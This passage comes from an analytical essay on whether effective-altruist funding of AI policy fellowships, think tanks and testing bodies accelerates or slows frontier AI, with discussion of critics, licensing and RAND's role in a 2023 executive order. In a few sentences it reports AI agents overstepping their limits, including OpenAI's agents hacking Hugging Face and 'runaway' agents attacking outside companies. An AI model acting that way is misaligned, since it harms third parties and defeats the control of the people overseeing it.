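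This is a good reason to train people early. But it is still uncertain whether training them does more good than harm, because they start giving advice as soon as they have jobs, whether or not anyone has worked out which advice is good.

### Rules need people to write and enforce them

If Congress required safety tests for the most capable models, somebody would have to define which models count, choose the tests, detect models that companies hadn't declared, and defend the rule in court. An agency without staff who can do this will either copy the companies' definitions or enforce nothing. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025) warns that technical expertise in advanced AI remains concentrated in a handful of companies and that the government is trying to catch up.

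*12 Tentative Ideas for US AI Policy* (Muehlhauser, 2023) shows how much work even a short list of rules would create. Muehlhauser wanted the government to track advanced chips and license large collections of them, because a developer could otherwise evade the other rules by training on compute that nobody knew about. He also wanted a separate licence for developing frontier models, since officials would struggle to enforce security standards without one. He proposed independent audits and confidential reports of accidents and near misses, as in aviation. As far as he knew, nobody had worked out any of the twelve ideas in enough detail for a government to implement it immediately.

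He had also considered the worry about acceleration. In 2022 he weakly favoured subsidies for chip factories and public money for AI research. A year later he weakly expected them to do net harm, partly because they would probably bring powerful AI sooner. He was unsure about skilled immigration, which doesn't create talent but may move it to a country where it speeds up AI more. So the person in charge of the grants shared some of the critics' fears and judged policies by them, but his grantees, including CSET, did not have to do the same. He also sat on Anthropic's board, unpaid and without shares.

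Founders Pledge recommends Horizon on more modest grounds. Congress and federal agencies already regulate AI and will do more of it, and people who understand the technology can help them avoid regulating it too much or too little. Founders Pledge quotes Senator Ted Cruz, an opponent of heavy regulation, saying that Congress "doesn't know what the hell it's doing" with AI. The public sector can't easily hire technical experts by itself, because it recruits slowly and pays them far less than companies do.

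A donor who wants AI to slow down may worry that an expert will stop a clumsy rule that would have delayed the next model, even if the rule is bad enough that she is right to stop it. But an official who doesn't understand AI still has to take advice from someone, and the companies will supply it free. In offices where the alternative to a fellow is a lobbyist, the fellow probably makes acceleration less likely, even if she has no interest in slowing AI down.

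Ignorance can also make a race worse. Dafoe notes that General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, was able to encourage American decision-makers to believe their nuclear monopoly would last a long time because he controlled the information. Officials who depend on AI companies for information about rival developers could similarly become complacent, or panic. Their own experts would give them a more accurate picture, but it would calm them only if the rivals really were far behind.

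### Who is in post when a crisis comes

Muehlhauser advised people who shared his concerns to spend many years building credibility in preparation for what he called "AI crunch time", the period when people make the most important decisions. He guessed that if it came this century, it would most likely begin between 2025 and 2060 and last between two and fifteen years. Officials, executives and generals would rely on the advisers they already had, because training policy experts and getting them security clearances takes too long to do on short notice.

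In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock (2026) turn this into a general strategy. They want governments to avoid heavy regulation for now while building the institutions, legal powers and sources of information to regulate later. Their proposals include reporting duties for frontier developers, protection for whistleblowers, government testing before release and legal definitions that officials can update quickly. Winter and Bullock expect the burden on AI companies to be negligible and the main cost to fall on taxpayers. They think AI optimists and pessimists should both support building this capacity, even if they disagree about how to use it.

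Some pessimists don't share their premises, however. They assume that the benefits of transformative AI will probably outweigh its risks, and they count it as an advantage that their measures would hardly affect innovation. Someone who thinks the next two or three generations of models could be fatal wants innovation slowed now. She may still want the testing office and the reporting duties, but not as a substitute for limits.

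Preparing for a crisis also requires guessing who will make the decisions. A fellow who has spent five years working for a Senate committee may find that the president and three chief executives decide everything in a weekend. And if she has kept quiet about extinction risk to protect her career, as Dickens fears, her seniority will help only if she speaks up when the crisis comes.

It is less clear now than in 2020 that such people are scarce. The Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* argues that governments need more capacity to oversee AI and respond to incidents, but the number of applicants suggests that many people want to do this work. If many of the 3,700 were well qualified, funding another place would affect who does the work more than whether it gets done.

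### People who want a halt want capacity too

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute thinks the world is heading for catastrophe and wants an eventual halt to dangerous AI development. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, the research agenda of its technical governance team, Barnett and Scher (2025) call for government capacity before calling for a halt. They want an "off switch", the technical, legal and institutional machinery that would let humanity stop AI development on demand. They argue that people who disagree about whether to halt should be able to agree that a halt ought to be possible. They call on the US national security community to help build this capability and prepare for international agreements.

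Enforcing a halt would take a lot of staff. Inspectors would have to know where the advanced chips are and be able to tell a forbidden training run from ordinary computing. Diplomats would need to understand what other countries could hide. PauseAI, a group that campaigns for a moratorium, looks for points of control in the chip supply chain in *Building the Pause Button*. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the lithography machines used to produce the best AI chips. Each machine costs about $200 million, and the Dutch government already requires permits to export them. According to PauseAI, the machines also have remote kill switches, mostly in case of an invasion of Taiwan. These existing controls could help enforce a pause, but only a government that understands the supply chain could use them well.

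Muehlhauser also wanted something simpler, a power cutoff for large data centres that does not depend on a network. As far as he knew, most lacked one, and he cited a fire in Strasbourg that was worse because the building had no such switch. He thought being able to slow AI during the most dangerous period mattered more than slowing it now.

In April 2025 the Center for AI Policy, whose draft law Dickens liked, published a model bill called the Responsible AI Act, with testing requirements for advanced systems (according to *Jason Green-Lowe*, the center's page on its executive director). Those requirements would be useless without testers, so even a group that campaigned for hard limits was asking for a larger government with more expertise.

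All this weakens any general objection to government expertise, but it does much less to defend the particular expertise that donors have funded. An inspector who can verify a chip count is useful for a halt, while a generalist in a congressional office is useful only if she helps to create the inspector's job. Barnett and Scher also recognise a danger in building the ability to halt AI inside the national security establishment. In one of their four scenarios, the US government races to build advanced AI itself and takes control of its development worldwide. The officials who would run that project are largely the same ones who could run an off switch.

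### Should the government use more AI?

*The AI Adoption Gap* (2025), from Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, argues that the US government must also use AI more itself, and soon. A regulator that works at human speed could not supervise companies whose AI systems act much faster, and it might need AI tools just to check whether those companies were obeying the rules. Agencies that fell behind would depend on their suppliers for judgement as well as software.

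Forethought argues for starting early because slow adoption now makes rushed adoption more likely later. After a serious hack or a terrorist attack, an administration might order agencies to modernise at once. Agencies would then skip tests and buy from whichever companies were left in a more concentrated market. By then, the systems would also be more capable and more dangerous to deploy badly. Forethought therefore recommends hiring technical staff, simplifying procurement and funding NIST. It also suggests preparing teams of outside experts whom agencies could borrow at short notice, for example through the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, which brought Ben Buchanan to the White House.

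Forethought's paper calls for more AI adoption but, unusually for such a paper, lists acceleration among the risks. Other countries might see American adoption as a threat and speed up their own. Government purchases would probably increase investment in AI and leave less time to prepare for the most dangerous systems. Forethought thinks care can reduce these risks but not eliminate them.

Dickens objected on the EA Forum that the essay listed the dangers without weighing them against the benefits. Dickens argued that government contracts would raise AI companies' revenue and so bring powerful AI sooner, and that officials who relied on AI every day would be reluctant to restrict it because doing so would make their own jobs harder. Forethought had pointed out that Microsoft could get away with poor security because so many agencies depended on its software, and Dickens thought AI companies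 might end up in the same position.

The author replied that the effect on timelines was probably small, because private customers and investors dominate the market. Federal spending figures support this. Forethought cites a Brookings count that agencies had committed about $675 million to AI contracts by August 2023, some of it payable over several years, with 82% of the total for the Department of Defense. Better salaries for government technologists might even draw a few people away from frontier companies. The author also argued for weighing a slight acceleration against a policy's benefits rather than discarding the policy because of it.

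The author seems to be right about revenue, at least for purchases on roughly that scale. The point about dependence is more serious, because it concerns the government's willingness to act and would matter even if the contracts were tiny. One commenter doubted it and expected that officials who used AI would understand its faults better. Both effects are plausible, and nobody in the discussion had evidence from an agency that had adopted AI and then had to regulate it.

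### Competence without the will to use it

Dickens's deeper objection was that governments lack the will to regulate AI far more than they lack the competence. He thought California's SB 1047 was competently written, but the governor vetoed it anyway. Other campaigners make a similar complaint about the field's spending. By one estimate, AI governance has at least three researchers for every advocate, so many proposals have nobody to take them to the officials who could adopt them.

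Simple arithmetic helps to show what is at stake. Let *w* be the chance that a government wants to stop a dangerous system when the time comes, and *c* the chance that it can do so if it wants to. The chance that it succeeds is

*w × c*.

With invented values of 0.1 for willingness (*w*) and 0.5 for competence (*c*), the product is 0.05. Raising competence by 0.1 increases it to 0.06, while raising willingness by 0.1 increases it to 0.10. Someone who shares Dickens's view of these values should therefore fund advocacy. If the values were reversed, so that the government was willing but lacked competence, the same money would do more good in a fellowship.

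The two numbers also affect each other. A commenter who was generally more sympathetic to Forethought observed that many people oppose AI regulation because they expect the government to botch it, so a more competent government might find it easier to get support. Another reader replied that making the whole government more competent would take very long, and the public would take even longer to notice. That seems right, but a single respected testing office could establish itself much sooner.

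Dickens suspected that people with technical expertise, such as machine learning engineers, are on average less supportive of regulation than other people and keener to speed AI up. If so, hiring them could raise *c* and lower *w*, which would weaken the case for capacity more. He offered no data and said he could see the argument either way. A fellowship selects for interest in public service, so its fellows may not resemble the average engineer. The author replied that a government without its own technical staff would have to rely on outside groups to test AI systems and to judge which policies make sense.

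### What a public testing body can change

Britain's AI Security Institute is one example of this expertise in government. The government founded it in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and renamed it in 2025. Its staff test frontier models, some of them before release, for dangerous abilities such as hacking and for weaknesses in their safeguards. Ministers therefore don't have to rely only on developers' announcements to learn about these models.

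The institute's findings have changed some of what developers do. In September 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI both said they had fixed weaknesses in their safeguards after the institute's testers found them. The fixes were useful, but the companies had their own reasons to want them, and a better safeguard may let a company release a model sooner. Delaying a release would be a much bigger concession. Testing alone is not enough to slow AI, because the institute has no power to order a delay. A worrying result can delay a model only if the company agrees or the government finds another legal way to require it.

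### The same capacity under another government

This argument assumes that the people in charge will use the expertise roughly as its funders hope. An administration can instead ask its AI experts where to put data centres, or stop requiring the information they need. Loesel (2026), in *Washington Doesn't Need Beijing's AI Playbook*, recalls that President Trump rescinded Joe Biden's executive order on AI within hours of returning to office. This ended frontier developers' duty to share safety test results with the government, so staff who had learned to read those results were no longer entitled to them.

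Many advocates of state capacity also call for faster AI development. The Manhattan Institute's *A Playbook for AI Policy* (2024) recommends building state capacity for AI, overseeing the training of the strongest models, and deregulating energy production and data-centre construction. In 2025 the Institute for Progress (IFP) sent the White House a plan that began with building data centres faster and went on to government testing of AI models and recruiting "superstar AI talent".

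IFP has since also asked Congress to give CAISI, the US government's testing centre, at least $84 million a year and the authority to advise senior officials directly. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, which appears to be the same set of proposals, includes five criteria. One is that a policy should slow the spread of existing AI as little as possible and ideally speed it up. Another is that it should not create a regulatory apparatus that somebody is likely to misuse, for instance by concentrating power in a few companies. The first criterion concerns the use of existing systems, so it does not commit anyone to developing frontier AI faster, but it shows how far supporters of government capacity will go to avoid looking like opponents of AI.

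A donor who fears acceleration can fund capacities that are of little use for building the next model faster, such as a power cutoff in a data centre or a whistleblower office. Fellowships supply general expertise, which is much easier to use for other purposes. Their defenders can answer that nobody will install the cutoff, or know when to use it, unless someone in government has general expertise.

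## Critics outside the community who say the funding slows AI or protects large companies

Few outside critics of effective altruism worry that its money speeds up AI. Investors and Trump administration officials accuse EA-funded groups of burdening American developers with rules. Several academics object that the money helps the largest developers, because it draws lawmakers' attention to distant dangers and encourages them to favour licences that only rich companies could get.

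### The charge that EA slows American AI

David Sacks, the venture capitalist who was President Trump's "AI czar" until March 2026, made the best-known version of this charge. In November 2025 he blamed Americans' distrust of AI on a "Doomer Industrial Complex" of EA billionaires, as Roytburg reported in *You don’t hate AI because of genuine dislike* (2025). He drew on the work of Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher who has mapped hundreds of groups that want strict rules or a moratorium. She traces more than $1 billion in funding to a small circle of donors, with Open Philanthropy by far the largest. As evidence that the money had worked, Sacks cited polling in which 83% of Chinese respondents thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms, compared with 39% of Americans.

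The $1 billion pays for research on the risk as well as campaigns about it, and the polling doesn't explain the gap between the two countries. Open Philanthropy replied that it supports nonpartisan work to manage the risks and realise the benefits. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about EA, told Roytburg that most people fear cheating, bias and job losses, which are not what the billionaires talk about. Adelstein's answer looks weaker now, because *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini, 2026) cites a poll in which 63% of Americans thought AI posed at least a moderate risk of destroying humanity. But by then AI agents had hacked outside companies, so voters had reasons to worry that didn't come from donor-funded work.

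Sacks was more persuasive about state laws. Fortune (2026) reported that he said in January that "1,200 different AI laws" in the states could make America lose the AI race. A company that has to satisfy dozens of conflicting laws spends money and engineers' time on compliance, and it may hold a product back until its lawyers approve it. The laws would also slow frontier development if they covered training or cut deeply into revenue.

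But Horizon fellows work in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks, so it is odd to blame them for state laws. The charge fits the Center for AI Safety better, because it drafted the first version of California's SB 1047. Some of the laws Sacks dislikes also have little to do with extinction. Smith (2026) reports in *The Trump Administration’s AI Policy Framework Has an Ideology* that Sacks called state bills against algorithmic discrimination "ideological meddling". Other critics accuse effective altruists of pushing aside problems such as discrimination.

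The industry has paid for a campaign on the same theme through Leading the Future, a super PAC (a committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections). The super PAC launched in August 2025 with more than $100 million from backers including OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, according to The Washington Post's *Funding battle to influence US politicians and voters over AI* (2025). In a statement quoted in Fortune (2025), its leaders, Josh Vlasto and Zac Moffatt, warned of "a vast force out there that's looking to slow down AI deployment". Vlasto told the Post that the people worried about AI were formidable opponents who had spent a decade building think tanks and policy organisations.

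That autumn an offshoot prepared a multimillion-dollar advertising campaign calling for federal rather than state rules (Axios, *AI industry-backed group to spend millions pushing regulation agenda*, 2025). James Erwin, of the lobby group Americans for Tax Reform, concluded that the effective altruists' approach would leave America weaker and China stronger.

By September 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth was attacking effective altruism by name, and the Pentagon's research chief, Emil Michael, had called its ideology "dangerous". Shyam Sankar, chief technology officer of the defence contractor Palantir, compared concern about AI safety to Marxism, according to Yáñez-Richards (2026), in *Qué es el altruismo eficaz, su nexo con la IA*. A memo attacking the movement also circulated in the White House. Curi and Caputo (2026), in *Trump allies open new front on Anthropic CEO*, found that it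 was written by a Trump political adviser who was not on the White House staff. He emphasized shrimp, veganism and the rights of digital minds, topics that don't help determine whether a funded adviser ever delayed a model.

*How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative*, an investigation in the student paper The Stanford Review, traces the jobs, donations and funders behind an open letter of July 2026 in which 1,300 employees of frontier companies asked the government to slow automated AI development. It also notes that Representative Ted Lieu, who had taken donations from Anthropic, introduced an AI Kill Switch Act two days after OpenAI and Hugging Face disclosed that OpenAI's agents had hacked Hugging Face. These ties suggest that people who want a slowdown know and fund one another, but they don't show that the bill depended on the network, because a hack by runaway AI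 agents is reason enough for a congressman to act.

### What Politico and the Washington Examiner found

In *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* (Politico, October 2023), Brendan Bordelon reported that Open Philanthropy was funding the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, agencies and think tanks. Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, relied on three senators for AI legislation, and each had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who was planning a licensing scheme with Senator Josh Hawley, had a fellow who had come straight from OpenAI. Fortune (2023) described this as covert influence, which overstates it, since Bordelon found many of the placements on Horizon's own website.

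He had firmer evidence of lobbying at RAND. In April 2023, the month Open Philanthropy granted RAND $5.5 million for work on AI risk, the senior RAND researcher Jeff Alstott emailed a detailed licensing proposal to several members of the Omidyar Network, a philanthropic group. Alstott said he had shared it with about 40 congressional staff from both parties, and he asked the recipients to keep it off the public internet. RAND's spokesman confirmed the email, and said that the document was not yet final and that funders could not influence RAND's analysis. RAND's chief executive, Jason Matheny, also recommended licensing to a House committee. But Alstott and Matheny had both come from the Biden White House and may well have held the same views without the grant.

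There is less evidence about the fellows. Blumenthal's office would not say whether its fellow was working on licensing. Another senator's office said its fellow had little to do with AI. The Senate Commerce Committee said its fellow had worked largely on policy related to the CHIPS and Science Act, which includes provisions for AI research. The House Science Committee listed innovation and American competitiveness among the priorities its fellow served. Based on those descriptions, the two committee fellows were more likely to speed AI up than to slow it down.

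The Washington Examiner later counted nine Horizon placements in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones. It found two fellows whose published profiles mentioned export controls, the legal limits on selling advanced chips to countries such as China. It also pointed to Senator Jim Banks, who had hosted a fellow and in August 2025 introduced the GAIN AI Act, a bill to give American customers priority over foreign ones for top chips. His office did not answer when the Examiner asked whether the fellow had helped with the bill. Even if the fellow did, a bill that favors American chip buyers is a poor example of holding American AI back.

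Remco Zwetsloot, Horizon's founder, told Politico that the fellowship was "not for the pursuit of particular policy goals", did not screen for belief in long-term risks and did not steer fellows to particular offices. Mike Levine, Open Philanthropy's spokesman, said it had played no active part in screening, training or placing fellows, even while Horizon's founders were consulting for it. Bordelon had found an August 2022 document in which Open Philanthropy invited candidates "who share Open Philanthropy's interests in global catastrophic risks", but also promised ideological diversity and asked for no particular worldview. Open Philanthropy evidently hoped some applicants would share its concerns, but that is far from screening for belief. Samin's complaint that too few fellows worry about extinction also supports Zwetsloot's denial.

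### The watchdog's objection

Tim Stretton directs work on Congress at the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group. He told Politico that fellows should not work on issues in which their funders have specific policy interests, and should not draft laws or brief lawmakers where those funders might gain. "That is a conflict of interest," he said, describing the fellows as staff the AI industry was inserting into Congress.

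Horizon is not an AI company, so that description goes too far. But its funder, Open Philanthropy, had close ties to the industry. Its main donor, Dustin Moskovitz, had invested in Anthropic in 2021, and its former chief executive, Holden Karnofsky, was married to Anthropic's president. Moskovitz answered that any returns from his investment would go back into philanthropy. This removes the motive of private profit, though a donor can have a strong interest in a policy without profiting from it.

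Taken literally, Stretton's rule would end most specialist fellowships, because hardly anyone pays for expertise on a subject without caring about policy on it. Zwetsloot and Levine pointed out that other bodies, including the American Association for the Advancement of Science, fund technology fellows in Congress. David Skaggs, a former congressman who had chaired the board of the Office of Congressional Ethics, asked only for full disclosure of where the fellows come from. Disclosure would be easy to require of every sponsor, and an office could then discount a fellow's advice on licensing and still use her help with everything else.

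### Who gains from a licence

Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, told Politico that a licensing regime would entrench existing monopolies because only some companies could cope with it. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, who co-wrote the Biden White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, feared that Congress would turn its attention to AI only once and would focus on science fiction when it did. Levine replied that rules for frontier models impose special costs on rich companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, while start-ups building less dangerous systems would be exempt.

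Levine seems right about small companies and Raji about challengers. Suppose a licence costs $50 million a year and delays each frontier model by three months (both figures are invented). A leader with $20 billion in annual revenue would spend 0.25% of it on the licence. A challenger with $200 million would spend a quarter of its revenue, and may give up on frontier models. A start-up that never trains a model near the licensing threshold would pay nothing. The leader's next model would arrive three months late, but the leader would have one fewer rival if the challenger gave up.

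A licensing requirement can slow AI and strengthen the leading companies at the same time, and someone who fears extinction from AI might accept that. The later effects are harder to predict. Less competition could ease the pressure to hurry, or the leading companies could use their larger profits to buy more compute and train their next models sooner.

The leading companies disagreed about licences. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had urged Congress to adopt them, but Anthropic's Jack Clark opposed them in June 2023 because they looked like "picking winners". The suspicion has since shifted towards Anthropic. Crozier (2026) reported in *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells* that the company's allies back organisations that warn about AI. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz answers in *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther* that AI companies would hardly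 discourage their own staff from talking about extinction if the warnings were a marketing ploy. That is a decent argument about motive, but a rule can protect the leading companies even if nobody designed it to.

### How far to trust an opponent's complaint

Sacks and Andreessen have reasons to exaggerate, so their attacks are weak evidence that the funding slows AI, though an EA donor who wants AI to slow down might read them that way. A super PAC raises more money by opposing a "vast force" than by opposing a few dozen congressional staff. Curi and Caputo's sources said Trump's surrogates saw Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as an easy foil, and the midterm elections were weeks away. Forlini reads the attacks as a way to discredit worry about AI before it leads to legislation.

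Suppose a donor starts with a 20% credence that the funding noticeably slows AI. She thinks opponents would make the accusation with probability 0.9 if it were true and 0.7 if it were false. After hearing it, her credence should be

*(0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.7) ≈ 0.24*.

She has learned something, but not much.

Critics' spending is somewhat better evidence than their statements, because it costs them money. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) counts more than $180 million from AI companies, executives and investors to super PACs and groups that hide their donors, ahead of the 2026 midterms. The total includes money from Anthropic, so not all of it came from opponents of safety rules. The anti-regulation money suggests that some investors expect new laws to hurt them. But it goes into elections and advertising, so the donors are responding to the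 threat of regulation in general, and their spending is little evidence of whether a fellowship or think tank contributes to that threat.

An Economist leader, which appeared in the Hindustan Times as *Effective altruism is this century’s biggest idea*, says that the effective altruists who helped found AI companies have probably accelerated AI, so it is ironic that the administration fears the movement will throttle it.

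### Whether the backlash itself could speed AI up

EA-linked policy work might speed up AI by provoking a backlash. Advisers recommend rules, alarmed investors fund politicians who promise to speed up AI, and those politicians do more to speed it up than they would have if nobody had proposed the rules. A grant could then speed up frontier AI even though everyone it paid was trying to slow AI down.

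Parts of this story are true. The Week's *AI: The White House’s policy pivot* quotes the writer Mike Masnick, who recalls that the Biden administration's work with OpenAI and Anthropic on voluntary testing enraged investors such as Marc Andreessen, who later backed Trump. Trump followed Sacks's advice by repealing Biden's orders on AI safety and threatening to sue states that regulated AI. RAND had helped shape Biden's main order, so EA-funded advice had some connection to the policy the investors resented.

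It is much less clear that the reaction depended on EA. Andreessen's firm had billions in cryptocurrency as well as AI, and he had other reasons to want a friendlier government. The Post describes Leading the Future as partly a copy of Fairshake, a super PAC that led a coalition spending more than $130 million on the 2024 congressional races to win favourable rules for cryptocurrency. The crypto companies organised without a movement worried about extinction to provoke them, and AI companies probably would have too. Leading the Future also appeared soon after the Senate dropped a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws. An advocacy group had helped to coordinate opposition to the moratorium, so campaigners may have provoked the super PAC by winning that fight.

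Nor has the reaction consistently produced looser policy. By May 2026 the White House was considering a formal government review of new models before release, after the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model alarmed national security officials. Mowshowitz argued that autumn that attacks on people who warn about AI were having diminishing returns, and cited polling in which large majorities in both parties wanted immediate government action, even after a reminder about China. (He thinks AI is dangerous and is glad of the shift, though he doubted that its full extent would survive closer study.)

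Showing that the backlash speeds up AI would require records from before a policy change in which officials or donors gave EA-linked work as their reason for acting. The September memo does not qualify, because its author was looking for lines of attack, not explaining a decision. Comparing states would also help. Leading the Future planned to begin in New York, California, Illinois and Ohio, and a person familiar with its plans said it would concentrate on states whose laws seemed to match the "doomers'" aims or to slow AI. If industry money and looser rules followed EA-linked bills more often than consumer or civil rights groups' bills that would cost companies as much, the movement's involvement would look like part of the cause. The comparison would have to account for the size of each state's AI industry, since companies have more to defend in California whoever writes the bill.

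## Whether funded people change policy, and in which direction

A grant can speed up AI through government only if it changes who advises officials or what those advisers know, and the advice then changes a policy. Evidence for one step is often little help in judging the other. There is some evidence that the Horizon fellowship brings people into government who might otherwise have worked elsewhere, but very little about what their offices then did differently. RAND staff clearly helped with an important presidential order on AI, but they already knew the White House well and might have advised it without any grant.

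### Placements, publications and claims of credit

Counts of placements and retention are evidence only about the first step. The Washington Examiner reports that the two Horizon fellows whose profiles mentioned export controls both got offers to stay in government. One had worked for the House Foreign Affairs Committee and the other for the Bureau of Industry and Security, the agency that runs the controls. The offers suggest that the fellows did useful work, but they are weak evidence that either fellow changed an office's direction, because offices tend to keep people who are good at what the office already wants to do.

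Published work is better evidence of direction, though titles can mislead. Kraprayoon wrote *Accelerating R&D for Critical AI Assurance and Security Technologies* (2025) as a fellow in a part-time programme at the Federation of American Scientists. In the memo, Kraprayoon asks the government to speed up research on testing AI systems, protecting them from theft and keeping track of autonomous agents. Agencies could begin by moving 5–10% of their existing AI research money to this work, which would take a little away from research that makes AI more capable. But Kraprayoon also argues that distrust is holding back the use of AI, and would let companies keep full commercial rights to what the research produced. More reliable systems are easier to sell, so even after a close reading of the memo, it is unclear whether its proposals would make the next frontier model arrive sooner or later.

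Fellows also disagree with one another. A person close to Horizon told the Washington Examiner that some are sceptical of export controls and effective altruism. Some have published essays against apocalyptic arguments about AI and against overly burdensome regulation.

Claims about who influenced a policy come from people with reasons to exaggerate or downplay that influence. A think tank's director and its critics both want it to look influential, while a senator's office would rather not say that an outsider on a donor's salary wrote its bill. The most useful claims are therefore those that go against the speaker's interest or that both sides accept.

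Later careers offer some evidence about incentives, because a fellow who hopes to work for an AI company may be reluctant to recommend a rule the company would oppose. Pirate Wires, a technology publication, followed up President Biden's AI staff and found that most of the senior ones had gone to universities and think tanks, while some had joined the AI industry. This is mildly reassuring, but few of these senior officials had come through a fellowship, and their later jobs don't show what they did in office.

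### The missing comparison

The best evidence would come from comparing offices that got a fellow with similar offices that wanted one but didn't get one. Horizon's process could supply both groups, because fellows approach several possible hosts and can only work for one. A researcher could count the AI bills, hearings and letters from each group. A researcher could also track applicants who narrowly missed a place, to see how many entered government anyway.

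Founders Pledge, Dickens, Politico and the Washington Examiner did not compare fellows or host offices with similar ones outside the programme, so none of them isolated the programme's effect.

Congressional offices have too few fellows for even a well-designed comparison to reliably detect their effect. If 20% of offices without a fellow introduced an AI bill within two years, and a fellow raised that to 30%, this would be a large effect for one junior employee. To have an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual 5% significance level, a researcher would need about 290 offices with a fellow and 290 without. The Washington Examiner counted 15 Horizon placements in congressional offices. With 15 offices in each group, fellows would have to raise the share from 20% to about 70% for the researcher to have the same chance of detecting the effect. A null result would therefore be only weak evidence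 that fellows don't matter, and anyone who wants to know whether they do will have to trace particular decisions.

The realistic alternative to an EA-linked fellow may sometimes be someone paid by a donor with a stake in the AI industry. *Playing Both Sides* (Winters, 2022) describes Politico's reporting that Schmidt Futures, the philanthropic initiative of former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, indirectly paid the salaries of several people in the White House science office, one of whom became the office's chief of staff. Schmidt has invested heavily in AI companies.

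### The executive order of October 2023

Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. It is the best case to examine because its text is public, RAND staff had published their own proposals shortly before, and several people have described RAND's part in the drafting. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), is 36 pages long. Section 4 covers safety and security, and section 5 covers innovation and competition.

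| Provision | What the order required | Likely direction for frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| Reports on large models | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations tell the government about the training, their security and the results of their safety tests | Monitoring; slower only if the reports lead to further action |
| Reports on large computing clusters | Owners disclose each cluster's location and total computing power | Monitoring |
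| Foreign customers of US cloud companies | The Commerce Department proposes rules for reporting foreigners who train large models | Monitoring; possibly slower abroad |
| Foreign talent | Faster visa processing, clearer routes to residence and a programme to attract top researchers from overseas | Faster |
| Shared research computing | A pilot that gives researchers access to computing, data and models | Faster, if their methods reach frontier companies |
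| Research and training | At least four more national AI research institutes, in addition to 25, and a pilot to train 500 researchers by 2025 | Faster, but slowly |

The two reporting thresholds fit together. A cluster had to be reported if it could in theory perform 10²⁰ operations per second. At that speed it would take

*10²⁶ ÷ 10²⁰ = 10⁶ seconds*,

or about 12 days, to train a model at the reporting threshold. Real training runs use only part of a cluster's theoretical speed, so a month is more realistic. Officials would therefore know about the hardware before anybody could use it to train a model large enough to count.

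The reporting rules did not let the government block a training run or a release. A developer whose safety tests went badly had to report the result but could then carry on. The direct burden on developers was mainly paperwork. Reports can still matter, because a government that has seen alarming test results is more likely to look for a way to act on them.

The talent provisions look more direct, since they were meant to increase the supply of skilled workers, whom frontier companies need. But much of the language was weak, such as telling departments to "consider" new visa rules. The order also told them to review existing visa routes and publish a guide in several languages for AI experts. It could not raise the number of H-1B visas, which many technology companies rely on, because Congress controls that number. The shared computing was for the research community rather than the leading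 companies. On paper, the order did about as much to increase the supply of AI research as to restrain it, though this doesn't show how much such measures can speed up frontier AI.

Because the order includes both reporting rules and visa provisions, it probably shouldn't be counted as a win for caution alone or acceleration alone. Individual contributions to it are also hard to classify, because an adviser who helped with either section could have made the whole package easier to accept.

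### RAND's part in the order

Six weeks before Biden signed his executive order on AI, Jeff Alstott of RAND testified to a Senate subcommittee. Two of the three witnesses listed in the U.S. Senate's *Senate Hearing 118-136* (2023) came from RAND and CSET, which both had large grants from Open Philanthropy. Alstott (2023), in *Preparing the Federal Response to Advanced Technologies*, made six proposals. One used a threshold of 10²⁶ operations, the same figure as in the order. He described a system of that size as several times larger than any made before.

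Senator Ted Cruz, then the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee (2024), wrote to RAND's chief executive, Jason Matheny, that the order "captures all six" of these recommendations. It covers some of the same subjects, but a comparison of the two texts does not support the claim for the proposals on AI:

- Alstott wanted owners of clusters with more than 10,000 advanced chips to report them, secure them adequately and check the identity of anyone running a very large computation. The order required the reports, but it planned identity checks only for foreign customers.
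- He wanted frontier developers to maintain responsible security. The order made them describe whatever security they had.
- He wanted independent assessments before training, during it and before release, much as the Federal Aviation Administration reviews rocket launches. The government could hold back a model until its developer had fixed the problems. The order asked developers for the results of their own tests.
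- He wanted companies to be able to share safety problems under legal protection. The order created an advisory board on AI safety and security, which offered no such protection.

His other two proposals were about screening orders for synthetic DNA, which has no obvious bearing on the pace of AI.

The White House did not adopt the one proposal that would have let it block a frontier model. If it was working from RAND's ideas, it kept the parts that gave it information.

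The matching threshold looks like evidence of someone's influence, but it is hard to tell whose. RAND was in contact with the White House that autumn, so Alstott may have been telling senators about a figure that officials had already chosen. It is also a round number that several experts might choose independently if they wanted to cover the next generation of models but not existing ones.

Statements about how the order was drafted are more informative. According to the Washington Examiner, Matheny told an internal RAND meeting in October 2023 that its analyses had informed "a key executive action" due the following week, as well as new export controls. Cruz's letter cites a Politico article from that December, which reported that Alstott and others at RAND had given the White House "substantial" written drafts and were particularly involved in section 4. A RAND spokesperson described the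 work as initial recommendations for some provisions. Cruz was hostile to the order, which he portrayed as a plan to control speech, and RAND had reason to downplay its role. But both accept that RAND supplied material for the order and disagree only about how much. This is far better evidence of influence than exists for any Horizon fellow.

These accounts connect RAND with section 4, which contains the reporting rules, but not with the visa and research computing provisions in section 5. If RAND's drafts made a difference, they most likely led to closer monitoring of frontier developers. A critic who thinks EA-linked advice speeds up AI would do better to investigate who wrote section 5. CSET had studied how to bring more AI scientists and engineers to the United States, so its staff are plausible contributors, but showing that they were involved would take drafts or emails like those Politico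 described for RAND.

### Whether the grants mattered

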